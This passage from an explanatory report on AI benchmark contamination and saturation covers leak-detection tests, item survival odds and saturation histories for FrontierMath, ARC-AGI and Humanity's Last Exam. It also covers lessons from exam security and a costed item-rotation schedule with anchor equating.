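*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a black-box test that needs no preparation. Copies of a model delete parts of a question, reword it and add irrelevant text, then another copy answers from the damaged versions. The researchers treat a higher score on these than on a faithful copy of the question as a sign of contamination, and they found such gains in several models. This evidence is weak because the experiment used only 100 questions and sometimes compared one faithful copy with several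 damaged ones. Several rewordings may simply make a question clearer, so a fairer comparison would use equal numbers of faithful and damaged copies.

### Acting on the result

A positive result is a reason to investigate but not proof of a leak, because false alarms are common when evaluators test many models. Suppose one model in ten has benefited from a leak, and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the test detects 80% of real leaks, about 64% of its positive results are correct. If it detects only 30%, most positive results are false alarms.

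The evaluator should first check for marking errors, different settings and unequal difficulty, then repeat the comparison with a fresh batch from the reserve. Because the developer has already received the used items, the evaluator can also ask it to search its training data for them. Access logs and marked copies may show where the leak began. If the result is the same after these checks, the evaluator should publish the reserve score as the main result and explain why the used score is unreliable. It should not accuse the developer of cheating on this evidence alone, since the items may have entered training by accident, or the developer may have used scores on them to choose between versions of its model.

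After a negative result, the evaluator should publish the smallest leak the test could reliably have found. For GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, "we would probably have detected a gain of 21 points" is much more informative than "we found no significant difference".

If the result is unclear, the evaluator should collect more data, but decide in advance how much. If it keeps adding items and stops as soon as the gap becomes significant, its false-alarm rate will be far higher than the stated 5%. Extra runs of the same model reduce some of the noise, and a new batch of items or the developer's next model provides more independent evidence.

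Until then, the evaluator should publish both scores, and readers should choose between them based on which error would be worse. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model should rely on the lower score. If a high score would trigger extra safeguards, it is safer to act on the higher one.

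## How long a commissioned set lasts

A commissioned set stops being useful when its items leak, when the best models answer nearly all of them (saturation), or when its answers go out of date. Its life ends with whichever comes first:

useful life = min(time to leak, time to saturation, time until the answers are out of date)

An evaluator can delay a leak by exposing the items less often, but saturation depends on how quickly developers improve their models. FrontierMath saturated within two years, although nobody has shown that it leaked.

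### The chance that an item survives

Suppose that each exposure of an item carries a chance q of putting it into some model's training data. If exposures are independent, the chance that the item has not leaked after k of them is

S(k) = (1 − q)^k

| q | After 10 exposures | After 20 | After 80 | Exposures until the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 92% | 693 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 45% | 69 |
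| 5% | 60% | 36% | 2% | 14 |

If the hospital from the earlier examples tests ten models a year, each item has about ten exposures a year. Several runs of one model on the same day count as a single exposure, since the developer learns little from the repeats. The chance of survival falls to half after almost seven years at q = 1%, but after only about 16 months at q = 5%. If the set would saturate after 20 months, a leak is more likely than not to come first only when q is above about 4%.

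Nobody knows q, because evaluators cannot see what enters a developer's training data. A clean record is only weak evidence that q is low. After 20 exposures without a leak, q could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and after 80 it could be as high as 3.7%. Those limits also assume the evaluator would have noticed any leak, which is doubtful with the available tests.

Exposures are probably not independent either, because one company's systems handle every request to its models in much the same way. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a developer never trains on API requests, and a 10% chance that its filters are so poor that each exposure has a 10% chance of causing a leak. The average q is 1%, as in the table's middle row. But after 80 exposures to this developer, the item's chance of survival is 90%, rather than the 45% it would be if exposures were independent. If the filters are poor,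 the item has almost certainly leaked by then, and if the developer never trains on requests, further exposures do no harm.

Items also tend to leak together. With q = 1% and 20 exposures, the formula gives about 55 leaked items out of 300. In practice, a stolen file or mishandled log could expose all 300 at once, and in many other cases none would leak. The formula is useful for comparing testing schedules, but it can't predict when a particular set will fail.

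Answers go out of date at different rates. A correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct, although a new paper may make the problem much easier. A medical answer can suddenly become wrong when a regulator withdraws a drug or specialists change a guideline, so the hospital would need a doctor to reread every item each year. At half an hour per item and $100 an hour, rereading 300 items would cost $15,000, which is worth spending to avoid publishing scores based on outdated medicine.

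### Why a high score carries little information

A set becomes less informative well before a model reaches 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) represents the relation between a model's ability and its score with an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The curve is steepest at a score of 50%. At 98% it is about a thirteenth as steep, so a gain in capability that would add 5 points near 50% adds only 0.4 points, or about one item in a set of 300.

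### FrontierMath, 2024 to 2026

The table follows the leading scores since Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Tier 4 did not exist until 2025.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Under 2% | |
| December 2024 | o3, as reported by OpenAI | 25% | |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026, version 2 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |
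| September 2026, version 2 | GPT-6 Astra, as reported by OpenAI | | 98% |

Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 itself to get their scores. The jump between the two scores overstates the models' progress, because version 2 corrected or removed the faulty problems that had lowered earlier scores.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Tier 4 as saturated. The model solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%), while Claude Fable 5 solved 36. If GPT-6 Astra solved those same 36 and four more, the models disagreed on only four problems. With two equally good models, all four disagreements would favour the same model 12.5% of the time, so even a ten-point lead on this set is weak evidence of a difference.

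FrontierMath was useful for 19 to 22 months before models saturated it. OpenAI had the solutions to some of the problems, and comparisons between those problems and the ones withheld from it could have missed a sizeable leak. But OpenAI's access cannot explain the saturation, because the first model to pass 85% came from Anthropic, which did not have that access.

The harder tier extended the set's useful life only a little. Mathematicians finished writing Tier 4 in 2025, and about a year later Claude Fable 5 scored as well on it as on the easier tiers. A commissioner who responds to high scores by ordering harder items of the same kind may get only another year of use.

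Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) similarly concludes that the usual recipe for a reasoning test is now obsolete. That recipe uses text-only tasks that are easy to mark, take an expert several hours, and are still too hard for models. Epoch AI advises test-makers to give up at least one of these features. For example, its staff photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored around 40%, although people could probably do it in under half an hour.

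FrontierMath Erdős instead drops the requirement that experts can already do the task. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per attempt at each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four other models tested solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five in all.

Once solutions enter training data, Epoch AI can leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ended and compare models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair without secrecy, but each solution shrinks the test. If all five of GPT-6 Astra's solutions enter training data, 63 problems will remain for later models.

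### ARC-AGI's three levels of secrecy

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns one grid into the other, and the test taker applies the rule to a new grid. The rules differ from task to task, and most people can work them out without training.

The non-profit ARC Prize now runs the test and divides the tasks by how many outsiders may see them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes this division for the second version of the test.

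| Part of ARC-AGI-2 | Who can see the tasks | How often ARC Prize uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | No limit |
| Semi-private, 120 tasks | Companies whose models ARC Prize tests over an API | For every model on its official leaderboard, and for the running standings of its contest |
| Private, 120 tasks | A few trusted parties | For the final ranking of the contest |

The contest lets outsiders compete on the semi-private and private tasks without reading them. Contestants submit a program, and ARC Prize runs it without internet access. In 2025, 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions, and the standings gave them information about the semi-private tasks throughout the contest. The teams learned their results on the private tasks only at the end.

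ARC Prize had been less careful with the first version. Four competitions had used the same 100 private tasks and returned about 10,000 scores to contestants, according to its 2024 technical report. The organisers warned that the scores revealed a little about the tasks and increased the risk of overfitting.

In its testing policy, ARC Prize acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time" from the semi-private set and gives this as its reason for not calling the set private. It requires a zero-retention agreement from every company it tests and keeps web search off. It tests only selected models, partly to limit exposure. Commercial models normally qualify only if the company's API earns more than $10 million a month, because ARC Prize expects commercial pressure to lead such companies to build models that do well beyond the benchmark. It also plans to release a new version of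 the test about once a year.

ARC Prize also watches the gap between scores on the public and semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows, it suspects that the semi-private tasks have leaked or that developers have overfitted to them. The gap is less informative when scores are high, because two scores that both approach 100% must converge even without a leak. It is also noisy when the sets are small. For outside submissions to ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize expects the two scores to agree within 3 points. But for a program that solves half the tasks, the semi-private score alone has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the rule could reject many honest results.

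Each version of ARC-AGI has so far saturated faster than the one before. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the first version's semi-private tasks in late 2024, five years after that version appeared. ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025. The best contest entry that year scored 24% on its private tasks, but by September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues were still previewing ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, in January 2026. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on it, although with OpenAI's own testing software, and no other model in OpenAI's comparison scored above about 30%. Replacing the tasks once a year would have been barely often enough for ARC-AGI-2 and too slow for ARC-AGI-3.

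Nobody has shown that a semi-private or private task leaked. Chollet and colleagues are more concerned about models that have learned a lot about this kind of puzzle. Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers and referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers, although the prompt had not mentioned the colours. This suggests that the model was familiar with the public tasks, and keeping the other tasks secret does not prevent that.

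### Humanity's Last Exam and GSM1k

Humanity's Last Exam held back some questions to check whether models had overfitted to the 2,500 public ones. The held-back questions are not fully secret, because screening had already exposed the drafts to several developers.

The public part is not yet saturated. In OpenAI's comparison of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 65.0% with tools. But the room for improvement is less than the remaining 35 points, because some answers in the key are wrong. If the 18% rate of expert disagreement in biology, chemistry and health applied to the whole exam, a perfect model would score only about 82%. Copies of the answers on public websites are also a threat, especially when models can search. There is no public evidence that the held-back questions leaked into training.

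Scale AI promised to release GSM1k's arithmetic problems once leading open models scored 95% on them or a set date in 2025 arrived. The score condition accounts for saturation, and the date prevents Scale AI from keeping the problems secret indefinitely. The score condition was nearly met, since the best model on Scale AI's own mathematics leaderboard had already scored 96.6%. No leak of the unpublished problems is known, but the date has passed, so an evaluator should now treat GSM1k like any other public test.

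### How testing bodies protect examinations for people

Organisations that test people have dealt for decades with secret questions becoming less useful as more people see them. Many of their exams are adaptive, with a computer choosing each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. Without a limit on how often each question is used, the computer would show the most informative ones to almost everyone.

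In 1985, Sympson and Hetter proposed a widely used method for limiting how often a test shows each item. When the computer selects an item, it shows that item with probability K and otherwise moves on to another suitable one. Suppose the computer would select an item for half of all candidates, but the testing body wants no more than 20% of candidates to see it. K is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The testing body finds the right K for each item by simulating many candidates beforehand.

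Candidates have still managed to steal questions in large numbers:

- In 1994 Kaplan, a company that coaches people for examinations, sent employees to sit the new computerised GRE, an American entrance test for graduate schools. They memorised questions and showed how often the test reused them. ETS, which runs the GRE, briefly suspended the test and sued Kaplan.
- In 2002 ETS found websites in China and South Korea where candidates had posted questions from memory. Average verbal scores in the region had risen by as much as 100 points on a scale from 200 to 800. ETS withdrew the computerised test from China, Taiwan and South Korea and went back to paper.
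- In 2008 the owner of the GMAT business-school test won about $2.3 million from the operator of ScoreTop, a website where users shared live questions. It also cancelled the scores of 84 candidates.
- In 2010 the American Board of Internal Medicine sanctioned 139 doctors for sharing or seeking questions through a coaching course.

Testing bodies search the web for stolen questions and look for signs of leaks in how candidates answer. A question may have leaked if it suddenly becomes easier while similar questions do not. A candidate who correctly answers a two-minute question in ten seconds may have seen it before. Testing bodies remove suspect questions from scoring and retire them.

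An AI evaluator can watch for items that suddenly become easier, but response time is a less useful sign of a leak. The nearest equivalent is the number of tokens a model writes before it answers, which varies enormously even without a leak. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens on one ARC-AGI-1 task, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. A low token count is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised the answer.

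### Why a model is a different kind of candidate

People who take a test remember far less of it than an API request reveals, and their leaks do less damage. A leaked exam question helps only the candidates who find it, so most other scores remain valid. When a developer trains a model on a test item, every copy of that model has the advantage, and models built from it may have it too.

Developers bring new models for evaluation several times a year, whereas most people sit a given examination once or a few times. Each new model can also be trained on data the developer collected while an evaluator tested the previous one.

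AI evaluators do have two advantages over testing bodies. They may expose an item to only ten models a year, while a large examination exposes it to thousands of people. An item has an even chance of surviving 2,000 exposures if q, the chance that a single exposure compromises it, is about 0.035%, and the same chance of surviving ten exposures if q is almost 7%. An evaluator can also negotiate a contract with each of the few developers whose models it tests, which a testing body could not do with every candidate.

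Evaluators could limit each item's exposure, as adaptive tests for people do, by giving each model a random third of the items. Comparisons between models would then be far less precise. With one run per model, the smallest gap that evaluators could reliably detect between models scoring near 50% would rise from about 8 percentage points to about 20. Adaptive tests avoid much of this loss because testing bodies measure each question's difficulty on many candidates beforehand. AI evaluators rarely have enough models to do the same.

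### Retiring and replacing items

Truong and colleagues argue that, besides hiding a test, evaluators have to keep renewing it by rotating hidden sets, generating new items or limiting repeated exposure. With rotation, an evaluator replaces part of the set on fixed dates, whether or not it suspects a leak. Rotation suits AI tests because an evaluator can rarely tell which items have leaked.

A random part of each new batch should go into the reserve for leak checks. The reserve cannot also be a routine source of replacements, because an evaluator that keeps moving reserved items into use will soon have none left for checks.

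Publishing retired items lets outsiders look for errors and gives the item writers credit. Exams for people offer a precedent. A 1979 New York law required companies that run university admissions tests to disclose questions and answers after use, and the organisation behind the LSAT law-school test has published dozens of past papers. But models trained on the published items can learn the templates behind the secret ones. An evaluator should therefore publish an item only after retiring any others that closely resemble it.

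New items make scores from different years hard to compare, since the new version may be easier or harder than the old one. Testing bodies solve this with anchor items, which appear in both versions. Kolen and Brennan, in a standard textbook, suggest using anchors for at least a fifth of a test, or about 30 items if the test is very long.

Suppose the hospital keeps 60 anchors and writes 240 new items. Last year model A solved 60% of the old items, and also 60% of the anchors. This year model B solves 75% of the anchors and 70% of the new items. The curve in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* turns these scores into a common scale if one takes the logarithm of the odds, and if α is the same for both groups of items:

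- On the anchors, A's value is ln(60/40) = 0.41 and B's is ln(75/25) = 1.10, so B is 0.69 ahead.
- On the new items, B's value is ln(70/30) = 0.85.
- A's value on the new items would therefore be about 0.85 − 0.69 = 0.16, which corresponds to a score of 54%.

A would have scored 54% on the new items, compared with 60% on the old ones, so the new items are harder. B's improvement over A is therefore larger than the ten-point difference between their published scores of 60% and 70%. But with only 60 anchors, the 15-point gap between the models on those items has a standard error of about 6 points. Running several older models on the new items would make the link more precise, if developers still offer those models.

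Leaked anchors distort the link. If B had trained on some of them, its advantage over A would look too large and the new items would look harder than they are. The hospital should compare the anchors and drop any that have become much easier than the rest.

### A replacement schedule for 300 items

If each item stays in use for L years, the evaluator needs 300/L new items a year to keep the set at full size. The table assumes ten exposures a year and the cost given earlier of $2,200 per replacement.

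| Years in use | New items per year | Cost per year | Chance of no leak by retirement, q = 1% | Same, q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | $660,000 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 150 | $330,000 | 82% | 36% |
| 3 | 100 | $220,000 | 74% | 21% |

Two years is a sensible starting point for how long a commissioned set will last, given how quickly FrontierMath saturated. The hospital would divide the items into groups of 150 and replace the older group every January.

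| Year | Groups in use | Group retired at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A and B | A |
| 2028 | B and C | B |
| 2029 | C and D | C |

Group A is used for only one year so that the rotation can begin. Any two neighbouring years share 150 items, which serve as anchors without extra work. The hospital would also commission 50 items a year for the reserve, bringing the yearly total to 200. If it accepts 60% of drafts, authors must write about 330 drafts a year, and the annual cost rises to $440,000.

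Some items will not last two years. If 5% go out of date each year, the hospital has to replace about 15 more, and should keep a few spares.

If scores rise faster than expected, the hospital should bring in the next group, with harder or different tasks, ahead of schedule, while the best models still miss perhaps a fifth of the anchors. Anchors stop working as models approach 100%, because the link then depends on very few mistakes. On 150 anchors, a model with three errors scores 98%, and one more or one fewer error changes its odds of a correct answer by a quarter to a half.
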